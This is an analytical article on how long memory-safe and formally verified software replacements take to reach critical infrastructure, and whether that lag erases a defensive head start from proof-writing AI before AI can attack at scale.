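# Adoption lag: how long verified software takes to reach critical infrastructure, and whether the delay erases a head start on dangerous AI

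## What verified replacements are and how adoption lag is measured

A verified replacement is a software component that does the job of an existing one and is either written in a memory-safe language or formally verified. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, Go and Java, prevent a program from reading or writing memory it should not. Formal verification takes much more effort and produces a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program meets a written specification. Computer scientists have known for decades how to build programs in which whole classes of security flaws cannot occur, but nearly all the software that runs pumps, breakers, rail signals and hospital machines contains flaws that an intruder can use.

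Most critical infrastructure, meaning the systems whose failure would endanger a country's security, economy or public health, still runs without verified software. Adoption lag is the time from when someone can make a verified replacement to when it runs in a given share of the systems that need it. Since about 2023, this delay has mattered to people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing great harm. Some of their proposals depend on AI becoming good at proofs before it becomes good at attacking software, which would give defenders a head start. The value of that head start depends on how fast institutions install what the AI produces.

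### A buffer overflow

Take a small network service that looks people up. A visitor sends a name, and the service sends back that person's office and phone number. In C, the language of most operating systems, the part that receives the name could be two lines long:

```
char name[512];
gets(name);
```

The first line of code sets aside 512 bytes of memory. The second copies a line of input into that space without checking its length. If a visitor sends a longer line, the excess overwrites memory that the program uses for something else, often including the address it will jump to when it finishes the current routine. This is called a buffer overflow, and an attacker who knows the memory layout can use it to replace that address and make the machine run their own code.

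In November 1988 the Internet Worm spread partly through fingerd, a Unix service. Its protocol set no limit on the length of a request, but the program had a buffer of fixed size. According to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a US committee's study of military software, the flaw had rarely caused more than a mysterious crash until somebody set out to exploit it. In a related error, a program keeps using a region of memory after handing it back for reuse.

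Thirty-odd years of careful coding, automated testing and compiler defenses have made such errors harder to exploit but have not eliminated them. Google's Chromium team reported in 2021 that these errors accounted for more than 70 percent of its security vulnerabilities, and the committee cites similar figures from Microsoft, Apple, Mozilla and the Linux kernel developers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), describes memory-safe languages as the most comprehensive remedy for these errors.

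### What a memory-safe language rules out

A memory-safe language blocks illegal memory accesses in two ways, and most languages use both. The compiler can analyze the program beforehand and refuse to build it if an illegal access looks possible. This doesn't slow the program down, but any practical analysis also rejects some safe programs, which programmers then have to rework. The program can also check each access as it runs and stop when a check fails, which makes it somewhat slower. Rust does much of its checking in the compiler and performs about as well as C, which is why companies that once thought C unavoidable have adopted it.

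If programmers rewrite the lookup service in Rust, an overlong name causes an error or, at worst, a halt, and the visitor can no longer plant code. But a visitor who can make the service halt at will can still keep it offline. A memory-safe service might also send out home addresses along with office numbers because a programmer misread the requirements. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* claims that memory-safe languages can prevent every type of memory safety vulnerability, which is about right for code written wholly inside the language's rules. But Rust and similar languages also let experts switch the rules off for marked passages, and let programs call libraries written in C. A Rust program that calls an old C library inherits the library's overflows.

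Partial replacements complicate any count of adoption. A controller with a new Rust front end and a twenty-year-old C library behind it is partly a verified replacement, so two surveyors could reasonably classify it differently.

### What a proof adds, and what it rests on

A proof starts from a specification, a precise statement of what a program must and must not do. The specification for the lookup service might require it to answer every request with the office and phone number of the person named, or with "not found", and to change no stored data. A proof shows that the program meets the specification for every possible request, including those that nobody thought to test.

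The best-known large example is seL4, a microkernel (the small innermost part of an operating system). Its makers describe it at three levels, as an abstract model, the C code and the binary code the processor runs. They prove security properties of the abstract model, then prove that each lower level does only what the level above it permits, so the properties also hold for the C and binary code. At its release in 2009, the kernel had about 10,000 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof. The proofs have since grown to more than a million lines. seL4's makers point out that the proofs also rule out buffer overflows, because a kernel that overwrote its own memory would be doing something its specification does not allow.

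There is good evidence that such proofs hold up in practice. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C into machine instructions, and its developers proved its internal algorithms correct. In 2011 researchers built a tool that generated random C programs and compared the results from different compilers. They found hundreds of bugs in the mainstream compilers. In CompCert they found only a handful, all in a part that nobody had yet verified, despite spending about six years of processor time trying to break the verified part.

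The trusted base is everything a proof relies on but does not cover. Klein (2009), which announced seL4, listed the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management, and hardware as its trusted base. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now verifies the output of the compiler and linker on supported processors, so users need not trust either one, but hand-written assembly, boot code, and cache handling still rely on careful manual review.

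The specification is also part of the trusted base, and probably the part that laypeople most underrate. The Lean project's slides of June 2026 describe how a general-purpose AI, working on its own, converted zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, into Lean, a programming language in which one can also write proofs. The AI's version passed the existing test suite, and the AI proved the code correct. The theorem it proved states that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the data fit within a stated size limit. A "compressor" and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. The theorem also leaves open what the decompressor does with a file that no genuine compressor made, which is the kind of file an attacker sends. The evidence that the new code behaves like the old library comes from the test suite.

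In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me), a programmer fuzzed a verified version of zlib by running it on large numbers of generated inputs. Over 105 million runs, the application code produced no memory errors, but the fuzzing found two bugs in code the proofs didn't cover. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run.

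The proof checker itself can fail. In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published a tiny bogus proof in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Lean displayed the proof as checked because of a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1. The Lean developers have a patch in a pre-release version. Lean's design offers some protection against such errors, since its core checker is small and several groups have written independent versions of it, so users can check a proof with more than one.

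Proof is still worthwhile, because a trusted base of a few components is far easier to guard than millions of lines of ordinary code. But the word "verified" is incomplete without a statement of what was proved. For example, engineers at Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of work, proved that for every input a small Rust parser returns normally, fails in a controlled way or runs forever, and never does anything undefined. This machine-checked proof establishes memory safety, but the parser could still give wrong answers or never finish.

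### Where the head-start argument comes from

Proofs have been so expensive that only small, critical, heavily used components got them, and specialists with doctorates in the subject usually wrote them. The idea that AI could soon supply proofs in bulk owes much to *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research.

Their case rests on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, so finding one can be very hard, but checking one is quick, and they point to a checker written in 300 lines of Python. Nobody therefore has to trust, or even understand, the AI that finds the proof. Machine learning has been good at this kind of search, as with Go and chess. The search is easier still if the AI can split a proof into shorter parts, since searching for two proofs of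 length n takes on the order of 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ steps, against 2²ⁿ for one proof twice as long. As signs of progress, they cite a system that proved 56.5 percent of the theorems in the Metamath library in 2020 and another that proved 82.6 percent in 2022. They admit that fully automated verification of code did not yet exist in 2023 and say they are "hopeful that it will soon be available".

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that critical infrastructure run proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification, on hardware that refuses to run anything else. They would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. People, with AI assistance, would keep control of the specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro think specifications are often easy to write, and give the example of requiring valid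 credentials to get into a computer. That requirement is easy to write down, but an intruder with a stolen password would satisfy it.

The paper responds to the objection that fully automating program writing and verification will take decades. It replies that, until recently, most AI researchers thought the same about what GPT-4 can already do. This answer covers how long the tools will take to make, but none of the six questions in the paper's closing FAQ is about how long the world's utilities would take to install the software they produce.

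*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a safety-critical AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee, which a verifier derives from a mathematical model of the world and a safety specification. Producing the proofs would take a lot of labor, but the paper suggests that an AI below ASL-4 could do much of it at a near-expert level. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a scale the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2023, and the paper takes ASL-4 and above to mean roughly human-level and superhuman systems. The proof-writing AI would interact only with a theorem prover and learn only mathematics and computer science, so it would know little about the world and have no way to act on it. If this works, the proofs could be ready before dangerous AI exists, which a head start depends on.

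In one of their examples, which is exactly the project at issue here, an AI software engineer infers from legacy code what the code was for, settles the specification with the people who depend on it, and writes a version that it proves free of bugs. In another, an AI translates C into Rust, with a proof that the two programs behave alike. The applications they single out include water supply, power grids, nuclear plants and dams, and they rate the vulnerability of these systems to cyberattack as possibly one of the biggest routes to catastrophe. They expect partial successes quickly, and think a full proof-writing system may be feasible "in the coming years". In a passage about AI safety generally, they also concede that solving the technical problems is not enough if the solutions are not implemented globally, and then turn to the technical side.

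The combined argument is that AI will learn to write proofs while it is still too weak to attack at scale, so defenders can use it to rebuild vulnerable software without the flaws that dangerous AI would later exploit. This works only if defenders can also install the new software before dangerous AI arrives, and neither paper supports that premise with an estimate.

The claim that AI can write the proofs looks much stronger now than it did in 2023, given the zlib conversion and Anthropic's announcement of a complete, 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The claim that this ability will arrive before dangerous capabilities looks shakier. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped to keep proof-writing apart from dangerous knowledge by training a narrow system, but a general-purpose AI converted zlib, and Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, produced the Fermat proof. The zlib fuzzing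 post also says that AI agents are getting very good at finding vulnerabilities in large systems. Estimating when AI will be able to attack at scale requires evidence about dangerous cyber capabilities. The head start may be short, or the dangerous capabilities may come first.

### The five stages of the delay

Five stages separate an AI that can write proofs from a water utility that runs verified software. The tool has to work, somebody has to produce the replacement, a maintainer or vendor has to accept it, in some industries a regulator or assessor has to certify it, and operators have to install it.

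The starting point for measuring adoption lag is difficult to define because a tool can work on one kind of software years before it works on another. The National Academies committee notes that formal methods work best on programs designed with proof in mind and are hard to apply to legacy code. Software that controls physical processes poses additional difficulties because it must meet real-time deadlines and the model has to include the behavior of valves and motors. Rebuilding a compression library with a proof therefore doesn't show that anyone can yet do the same for a gas turbine controller.

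Producing a verified replacement includes writing the code and the proof, which AI is speeding up, and writing the specification, which can be as complicated as writing the program. Legacy software is hard to specify because its users may depend on behavior that nobody wrote down.

Acceptance depends on the people who will maintain the component, so the teams behind two verified replacements worked to spare them from dealing with the proofs. In a project called Everest, researchers at Microsoft and the French institute INRIA wrote verified encryption code in an unfamiliar language, F*, and used a tool to translate it into readable C. Product teams could then inspect the code and use their existing compilers and debuggers. Amazon's engineers did much the same when they replaced the engine that decides who may access what on the company's cloud. They verified the new engine in the verification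 language Dafny and deployed it as readable Java.

Certification applies to aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, but hardly at all to web browsers. Where it applies, even a safer replacement component must be assessed, and a proof shortens that process only to the extent that the assessor accepts proofs as evidence.

Installation is easy to underestimate. Even after a vendor ships a memory-safe product, the installed base (all the copies already in service) stays the same until operators replace or update each copy. Operators whose equipment must not stop have to find a time to do this.

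The stages mostly follow one another, so their durations add up, and speeding one up can save at most the time it took. For example, with invented figures, if production takes four years, acceptance two, certification two and installation four, an AI that made production instant would cut the delay from twelve years to eight. Similarly, a company's promise to write all new code in Rust is evidence about production and acceptance, but it doesn't mean that any substation has a protected controller installed.

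### The arithmetic of coverage

Coverage is the share of exposed systems that run the verified replacement at a given date. Write C(t) for coverage t years after AI becomes able to produce replacements, and H for the head start in years. When AI can attack at scale, the share of systems still exposed is

1 − C(H).

Everything then hangs on the shape of C. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again at the end. The simplest such curve is the logistic, and two numbers fix it: the time m at which coverage reaches half, and the time w it takes to climb from 10 percent to 90 percent. At 10 percent the odds of finding a system covered are 1 to 9, and at 90 percent they are 9 to 1, so the odds grow by a factor of 81 every w years. That gives

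C(t) = 1 / (1 + 81^((m − t)/w)).

Suppose the head start is two years. If coverage takes ten years to reach half and ten years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, the head start ends eight years before the halfway point. Coverage is then 1/(1 + 81^0.8), or about 3 percent. If both periods are three years, the exponent is one third and coverage is about 19 percent. These figures are illustrations; the actual adoption times of memory-safe languages and verified software are documented.

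| Illustrative curve | Coverage after 2 years | Coverage after 4 years | 90% coverage reached after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 10 years, 10-year rise | 3% | 7% | 15 years |
| Half at 3 years, 3-year rise | 19% | 81% | 4.5 years |

Even on the fast curve, which would be remarkable for industrial equipment, four in five systems are still exposed after two years. Doubling the head start from two years to four adds more than sixty percentage points to the share of systems protected on the fast curve, but only about four on the slow one. Delaying dangerous AI and speeding up installation are therefore worth more together than either is alone.

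The formula is crude, and most of its simplifications overstate how well defenders are protected. It treats a covered system as safe, though a replacement that is only memory-safe can still have logic errors, and a proved one still depends on its trusted base. The logistic curve never reaches zero, so both cases begin with about 1 percent of systems already covered, a noticeable part of the 3 percent in the slow case. The curve also approaches 100 percent, though some old equipment may stay in service until it breaks. Finally, the formula counts every system equally. This understates the progress of a defender who protects the most important tenth first, but an attacker who needs only one way in may still succeed when nine tenths of systems are covered.

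People who look after encryption have worked with a similar sum for some time. A large quantum computer would break the public-key encryption that protects most communications, and the replacements have to be in place before anyone builds one. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that viable replacements existed but that the road to them was "neither easy nor fast". The rule that bears his name, Mosca's inequality, says there is trouble if

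x + y > z,

where x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the migration takes and z is the time until the threat arrives. If medical records must stay private for ten years, the migration takes seven, and a quantum computer is fifteen years off, then 17 exceeds 15 and the hospital is already late. The secrecy term is there because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it when the machine exists.

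The comparison is simpler for software flaws. If the count starts when AI can first produce the replacements, z is the head start H and y is the adoption lag. Most of x drops out, because an attacker cannot exploit a flaw in a program that the operator has already removed. The main question is then whether y exceeds H. Because some operators will finish years before others, the coverage curve replaces the single number y. A little of x remains, because an intruder who gets in before the replacement arrives can copy passwords or leave a back door elsewhere in the network, and installing a verified component afterwards does not undo either.

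## The view that slow adoption uses up the head start

People who expect the delay to outlast the head start point to how long earlier technologies took to spread, how much work remains after a proof is finished, and who pays for that work. Few of the writers they draw on had AI-written replacements for infrastructure in mind. The economists measured the spread of steamships and telephones, the security researchers want memory safety to spread faster, and the best-known writers on slow AI adoption find the slowness reassuring. Some parts of the case are much stronger than others.

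### How long earlier technologies took

In 1985 Samuel Redwine and William Riddle published "Software Technology Maturation", still one of the most cited studies of how software ideas catch on. According to Pfleeger (1998), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, they gathered case histories of ideas that mostly dated from the 1960s and 1970s, including Unix, structured programming, compiler construction, a US Air Force regulation on software, and formal verification. They followed each one through six phases: basic research, concept formulation, development, trials inside the group that built it, trials by outsiders, and popularization. The last phase had two milestones, when 40 percent and then 70 percent of the community used the technology.

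They found that a technology takes 15 to 20 years to mature, with a mean of 17 years, a fastest case of 11 and a slowest of 23. Locklear's master's thesis, *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (2019), gives this as the time to widespread use. But in the sentence Pfleeger quotes, the period ends when the technology has matured "to the point that it can be popularized and disseminated", before the wider community has adopted it.

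The 17-year figure also starts too early to compare with adoption lag, because it is measured from the first formulation of a concept, while adoption lag is measured from when somebody can make the replacement. A better comparison from the same study is the 7.5 years that technologies took, on average, to become widely available once developers had them. If we generously assume that half of the systems that need verified software have it after 7.5 years, and that coverage also takes 7.5 years to climb from 10 to 90 percent, the coverage formula gives about 4 percent after a two-year head start and about 11 percent after four years.

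Formal verification has spread more slowly than the average. Redwine and Riddle placed it in the fifth phase in 1985, when outsiders were already trying it, but four decades later its users are still mostly specialists.

Redwine and Riddle would probably have objected to using their numbers as a forecast. Locklear reports that they thought they had too few cases to establish a typical time, and considered it difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technology's timeline from those of others. Pfleeger adds that they were loose about what counted as a technology, so their average includes both a military regulation and an operating system.

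Those technologies also spread slowly mostly because programmers had to be persuaded to work differently. Redwine and Riddle's list of obstacles includes a lack of training, uncommitted managers, and practitioners who felt threatened by changes to a job they already did well. An operator can install a verified compression library without changing how anybody programs. The study also found that a technology spread fairly quickly when it was a small extension of something people already used, and almost at once when everybody recognized a crucial need for it. A drop-in replacement is a small extension, but its users may see no crucial need for it, because the old part still works. The study therefore has little bearing on routine component swaps. It is more relevant to the maintainers who have to accept code that comes with proofs they can't read.

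Economists have much more data, though none of it is about replacing software. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, and the median was 35 years. Ships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The average lag fell by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, though Comin and Hobijn note that it cannot continue forever.

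Use of a new technology grows quickly at first and then more steadily, so Comin and Hobijn infer that a country where growth is slowing faster started later. They fit the general shape of the curve to US data and then solve for each country's starting date. They set aside almost a third of the 1,278 results as implausible because these dated adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented. The resulting lag is the time until a country *starts* using a technology, so it understates the time to high coverage. But the average also includes poor countries, which makes it too long for an American or European utility. For example, they date the arrival of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States and 1959 in Nigeria.

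Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the exercise to 31 technologies for the World Intellectual Property Organization and found an average lag of 41 years. With some of these technologies, as with a verified replacement, the customer can't see the change. The table gives the paper's average lags for a selection of technologies invented since 1950, with a rough judgment about what the customer notices.

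| Technology | Invented | Average lag (years) | Does the customer notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen steelmaking | 1950 | 14 | No |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | No |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 14 | Yes |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | Yes |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 | No |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | Yes |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | Yes |

The unseen replacements took 14 to 56 years and the visible novelties took 2 to 14. These figures appear to favor the pessimists, though the unseen replacements all required building heavy plant, and software costs almost nothing to copy. 4G may be a better guide to how fast adoption could be, because everyone within range had coverage once a limited number of network operators upgraded their equipment. A vendor that could push a verified update to every controller it had sold might get similar results, if equipment life and certification allowed it.

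So the base rates are not enough to estimate the lag for verified software, but they do make a two-year lag look exceptional. Of the 31 technologies, only 4G reached the average country in under five years.

### The work that remains after the proof

The argument from later stages doesn't depend on historical averages, because acceptance, certification and installation would still take time even if AI could write the code and prove it correct instantly.

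Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor are the best-known proponents of slow adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides for a talk on their joint work, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades." Drawing on theories of how innovations spread, the two expect AI uptake to be slow in safety-critical settings, and they think that in other settings too it is slower than people commonly suppose.

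Their subject is institutions that adopt AI, and a water utility that installs a library written by an AI isn't quite doing that. The finished library contains no model, and an assessor can examine it like any other code. The worry that an AI system will behave unpredictably in a hospital therefore doesn't apply, but an AI-written controller still has to go through procurement, testing and certification like any other new controller.

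Narayanan draws a fairly optimistic conclusion from slow diffusion. He writes in his slides that there is work to do on catastrophic risks but "we're on track", and he advises policymakers to improve resilience and promote diffusion. Slow diffusion is reassuring if it slows dangerous uses as much as protective ones. That seems unlikely for cyberattacks, since an intruder doesn't need a certificate or a maintenance window. If institutions are as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor think and attackers are not, their premise supports a much more pessimistic conclusion than theirs.

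*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. This is a fair objection to forecasting AI's effects from the history of electricity. It is a weaker objection to using past technologies to estimate adoption lag, because replacing a controller in a pumping station is a familiar job whether a person or an AI wrote the software.

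Hamed Okhravi, a cybersecurity researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, is campaigning for memory safety, which makes his slow timeline harder for optimists to dismiss. In MIT's *Memory safety is at a tipping point* (2025), he says that now is the right time to move to memory-safe systems, yet he and his co-authors expect full adoption to take a long time, "likely decades". The US Department of Defense alone has billions of lines of old C and C++. Full adoption will require a combination of new hardware, software and techniques, each with its own costs and disruptions. The same article describes a US military research program that is building AI tools to translate C into Rust, so the estimate does not ignore AI.

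Okhravi is more hopeful about the most important parts. He suggests that a fighter jet's flight-control algorithm or munition-handling logic could be memory-safe, "say, within five years". This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and the customer in this case can write the requirement into a contract. Five years is still longer than the two-year head start used in the earlier examples, and the estimate covers only memory safety.

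*It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety* (2025), by Okhravi and 20 others from universities and industry, calls standardization an essential next step. Buyers currently struggle to require memory safety in new systems because the industry has no agreed definition to put in a contract. AI could draft such a standard in an afternoon, but the companies that must comply with it would still have to agree on it.

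Critics of formal verification as an AI safety strategy also expect AI to help with finding proofs but much less with the earlier work of modeling a system and specifying what it must do. They think major help with that work will come only with superintelligence, if at all, and that this will be too late. They were mainly considering guarantees about the physical world, such as that a DNA synthesizer can never make a dangerous pathogen. For ordinary software, their prediction already looks too pessimistic, since an AI has rebuilt zlib and proved a theorem about the result. The prediction is more persuasive for a controller whose specification has to describe pumps and valves.

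The critics also say that a proof describes a design, so somebody has to check that the machine in the plant matches it. They think this will take intensive and continuous physical inspection. For software alone this is overstated, since an operator can check a file against the vendor's digital signature in seconds. Where the guarantee depends on hardware, inspectors would have to go from site to site, and the time needed would grow with the number of machines installed.

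### Who pays and who benefits

An operator who replaces a working component pays for engineering, testing and downtime. Much of the benefit goes to other people, such as the households whose water stays on and the companies whose networks the intruder would have reached next. Economists call someone who enjoys a benefit without paying for it a free rider, and predict that people will buy too little of a good when free riding is easy.

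Write c for the cost of the replacement, p for the amount by which it lowers the chance of a disastrous attack over the equipment's life, L for the operator's own loss in such an attack, and E for everybody else's. The operator saves money by replacing the component if

pL > c,

but society as a whole gains if

p(L + E) > c.

In an invented example, replacing a controller costs a utility $10 million and removes a 1 percent chance of an attack that would cost the utility $300 million and its customers $2 billion. The utility would spend $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $3 million, so it keeps the old controller. Society is worse off, because the replacement would have prevented $23 million in expected losses to the utility and its customers.

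The gap is probably wider for shared open-source components. A volunteer maintainer does most of the work of reviewing a rewritten library, and every company that uses the library can wait for another to fund the review. Interconnection makes the problem worse by lowering p, because an operator gets less for its $10 million if an intruder can come in through a supplier's unprotected software.

One of Okhravi's co-authors writes, in a Light Blue Touchpaper post of the same title, that memory-safety technologies "struggle to make headway at scale" because of real costs, potential disruption and unclear market demand. The free-rider argument predicts this, but the same facts would fit a simpler explanation, that the technology is just expensive.

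Okhravi thinks attitudes to cost and risk are shifting. He contrasts breaches that cost billions of dollars with the $10 million or so that might have made the system secure. But he makes that comparison in hindsight. Before a breach, removing a 1 percent chance of losing a billion dollars is worth $10 million, and only if the operator would bear the whole loss.

The incentive problem is worst during the head start. By definition, AI can't yet attack at scale in that period, so a short-sighted operator estimates a low p. In the example, the utility would pay for the replacement if it thought the risk was 5 percent, since its expected loss would then be $15 million. It may well raise its estimate to 5 percent, but only after other utilities have been attacked.

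Even some of the strongest advocates of provably safe infrastructure suspect that society won't replace its insecure grid controllers, train networks and phone systems until AI-caused disasters force it to. They propose preparing detailed designs now, so that a plan is ready when demand arrives. This would shorten the production stage, but if they are right about the timing, most installation would begin after the disasters, when the head start is over.

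### Whether cheap labor changes the answer

The main reply is that those lags come from a period when skilled labor was the scarce input. Companies had to train programmers, pay specialists to write proofs and find engineers to test the results. If AI does that work, the history is a poor guide. Programmers don't have to learn formal verification, since they can ask an AI to do it.

Comin and Hobijn's model gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. In the model, a producer adopts a new method once its value covers the fixed cost of bringing it in, and this cost falls as the method drops behind the frontier. In the long run the lag is

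D = k ln(1 + b),

where b measures the barriers to adoption and k is a constant that depends partly on how fast technology improves. The factor 1 + b multiplies the cost of adoption, so each halving of it takes the same number of years off the lag. Suppose the factor is 8 and the lag is 15 years. Cutting it to 4 brings the lag down to 10 years, and cutting it to 2 brings it down to 5. The model describes countries and machinery, so applying it to utilities and software is a stretch, but it makes the disagreement clearer. If labor accounts for nearly all of the factor of 8, free labor removes most of the delay. If downtime, certification and reluctance to pay still leave a factor of 4, free labor saves five years out of fifteen.

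The reply is therefore strong against the base rates, especially Redwine and Riddle's, and weaker against the other two arguments. It has some force against the free-rider argument, because a lower c means more operators benefit individually. But if general-purpose AI does the work, attackers get cheap skilled labor too, so whatever shortens the adoption lag may also shorten the head start.

The view would be wrong if operators in an industry such as power or rail installed an AI-made verified replacement, whether memory-safe or fully proved, on most of their existing systems within the head start and before a disaster or legal deadline forced them to act. Counts of converted libraries or new Rust code wouldn't settle the question. The view would be much more plausible if replacements became nearly free and operators still didn't install them.

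## The view that the delay can be shortened or that partial adoption is enough

Some people who want AI to protect critical infrastructure think adoption doesn't have to be slow. In their view, verified software spread slowly because skilled people were scarce, and AI ends that shortage. Others accept that full coverage will take a long time but think defenders can do without it, because a small number of components account for most of the risk. Many writers hold some of both positions. However, the labor AI supplies is little help if operators don't install the new software. Protecting only the riskiest components also leaves a gap if attackers can use others.

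### Whether the delay was mostly the cost of labor

*Prediction*, a blog post by the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025), gives the simplest form of the argument. For most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them. He guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. If AI writes them instead, proofs become cheaper while bugs cost as much as before, so proof becomes worthwhile for many more programs. He also expects demand for proofs to rise, because programmers would rather have a proof than read through AI-written code.

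"The obstacle has always been cost," writes Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* He thinks cheap proofs would shorten more than the production stage. To make specifications easier, he suggests using a simple program as the specification. For example, a program that finds a name by reading the whole directory from top to bottom is slow but obviously right. An AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same answer. He also says that qualifying software for aircraft, cars and medical devices takes years but could take weeks.

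This last claim matters most for adoption lag and has the least support. De Moura gives no case of an assessor who accepted a proof and finished in weeks. A proof can show that the code meets its specification, but an assessor also has to decide whether the specification is right for a particular patient or aircraft, and whether the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

Galois, a company that builds verification tools, argues in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that defenders should stop racing to patch bugs and instead prove that whole classes of flaws are absent, starting with the systems where a proof gives the most immediate benefit. The paper reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month of 2026, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can use similar models to search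 for bugs, and they need only one good one.

Firefox is an odd example here because ordinary browser updates can deliver the fixes to most users. The argument better fits equipment that operators seldom update. Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, a nonprofit's summary of its plans, warns that an AI able to write both patches and exploits would favor attackers, since patches take time to deploy. Verified replacements also take time to deploy, but an operator might need far fewer of them. A plant that can stop its equipment only once a year can't keep up with monthly patches, but it could install one verified component and skip most of the later patches. It would still need patches for flaws in the trusted base.

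Atlas Computing expects AI to spread verification widely "in years not decades". Tegmark and Omohundro also count on AI to replace the "gargantuan effort" that people put into seL4. But Omohundro also blames part of the delay on computer scientists who argued against formal verification, especially three who did so in a 1979 paper, and he thinks they set the field back by decades. If he is right, making proofs easier to produce will remove only part of the obstacle, because some engineers will still think proofs are pointless. Kleppmann similarly expects that the limit will soon be the "culture change" needed for people to see that formal methods have become practical.

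### The Great Refactor

Bradley and Sastry give the most detailed plan built on cheap labor in *The Great Refactor*, a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. They propose a temporary nonprofit that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source code, mainly C and C++, into Rust before 2030, for about $100 million. The replacements would be memory-safe, and full proofs might follow later. The nonprofit would target libraries that many products depend on and few people maintain, especially those that parse files or handle network traffic.

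They call labor "the main bottleneck". Translating even a medium-sized C program into Rust used to take several person-years of work by engineers who knew Rust well, and there were few of them. They think AI has already changed this so much that people now spend longer reviewing translations than producing them.

Bradley and Sastry budget for 15 Rust engineers to validate the translations. Over five years, each would be responsible for about 1.3 million lines a year, or more than 5,000 every working day. Nobody can read code carefully at that speed. Bradley and Sastry plan to compare old and new libraries automatically, with experts as a final check, so their price of a dollar a line depends on the automatic comparison catching nearly everything.

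They estimate that the project would save about $2 billion. They assume that an exploited flaw costs $4.8 million on average, that attackers exploit 0.5 percent of flaws, that fixing a flaw costs $3,000, and that 70 percent of flaws are memory errors. If the savings include both attacks and repairs, each memory error that the translation removes saves

0.005 × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000.

Saving $2 billion therefore requires removing about 74,000 memory errors. If these are 70 percent of all flaws, the code must contain about 106,000 flaws, or roughly one per thousand lines. Bradley and Sastry don't list this density among their assumptions, and the savings are proportional to it.

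Nearly nine-tenths of the $27,000 comes from prevented attacks, and those savings arise only on machines that run the new code. If savings rise in proportion to coverage, the project pays for itself once about 5 percent of machines have the new libraries. That is a good reason for a government to fund it, but the project could pay for itself and still leave 95 percent of machines exposed when the head start ends.

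Bradley and Sastry acknowledge the problem in their list of limitations: "Software deployment and update adoption remains a bottleneck". They add that critical infrastructure often runs outdated software because operators worry about compatibility, resist change or fear disrupting a stable system. About 15 percent of their plan's annual budget would go to adoption, with $1 million for the salaries of five staff who would help developers switch and $2 million for grants to maintainers. That money helps with acceptance, but none of the budget goes to the operators who would have to install the verified software.

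So the claim that labor is the main bottleneck holds, at most, for the stages up to acceptance. A supporter of the labor argument could reply that installation is also largely labor, since engineers have to test compatibility, plan the change and rehearse it, and AI can help with all of this. The strength of this reply depends on what makes up the operator's costs. In the earlier example, a utility refused to pay $10 million for a new controller because it expected to save only $3 million. Suppose $8 million of the cost is engineering and testing, and $2 million is downtime. AI that cuts the labor cost by 90 percent brings the total down to $2.8 million, and the utility goes ahead. If the downtime alone costs $4 million, the utility refuses even when the labor is free.

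### Whether a few components carry most of the risk

People who favor partial adoption try to narrow down what needs replacing. Most of them offer a short list as the place to start and don't claim it would be enough, but their reasons for starting there also suggest how much replacing those items could achieve.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay for funders of security work, proposes fully verifying widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines. The limit reflects evidence that proof effort grows with the square of a program's size, which rules out Linux, at about 40 million lines. It suggests five candidates: the SQLite database, the libcurl file-transfer library, the zlib compression library, and KVM and Firecracker, which separate cloud customers' virtual machines. Together they total about 560,000 lines, or 1.4 percent of the size of Linux. SQLite runs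 on smartphones and in web browsers, and libcurl is embedded in billions of devices.

The essay's proposal requires a concrete adoption plan. The author warns that verified code may go unused if it runs slowly, doesn't fit the tools companies use to build their products, or offers different functions from the library it replaces, which would mean changing every program that calls it. Someone also has to redo the proofs whenever the library gains a feature. The author thinks AI can help with each of these problems but expects organizational inertia to persist, particularly among operators who hesitate to install even critical security patches.

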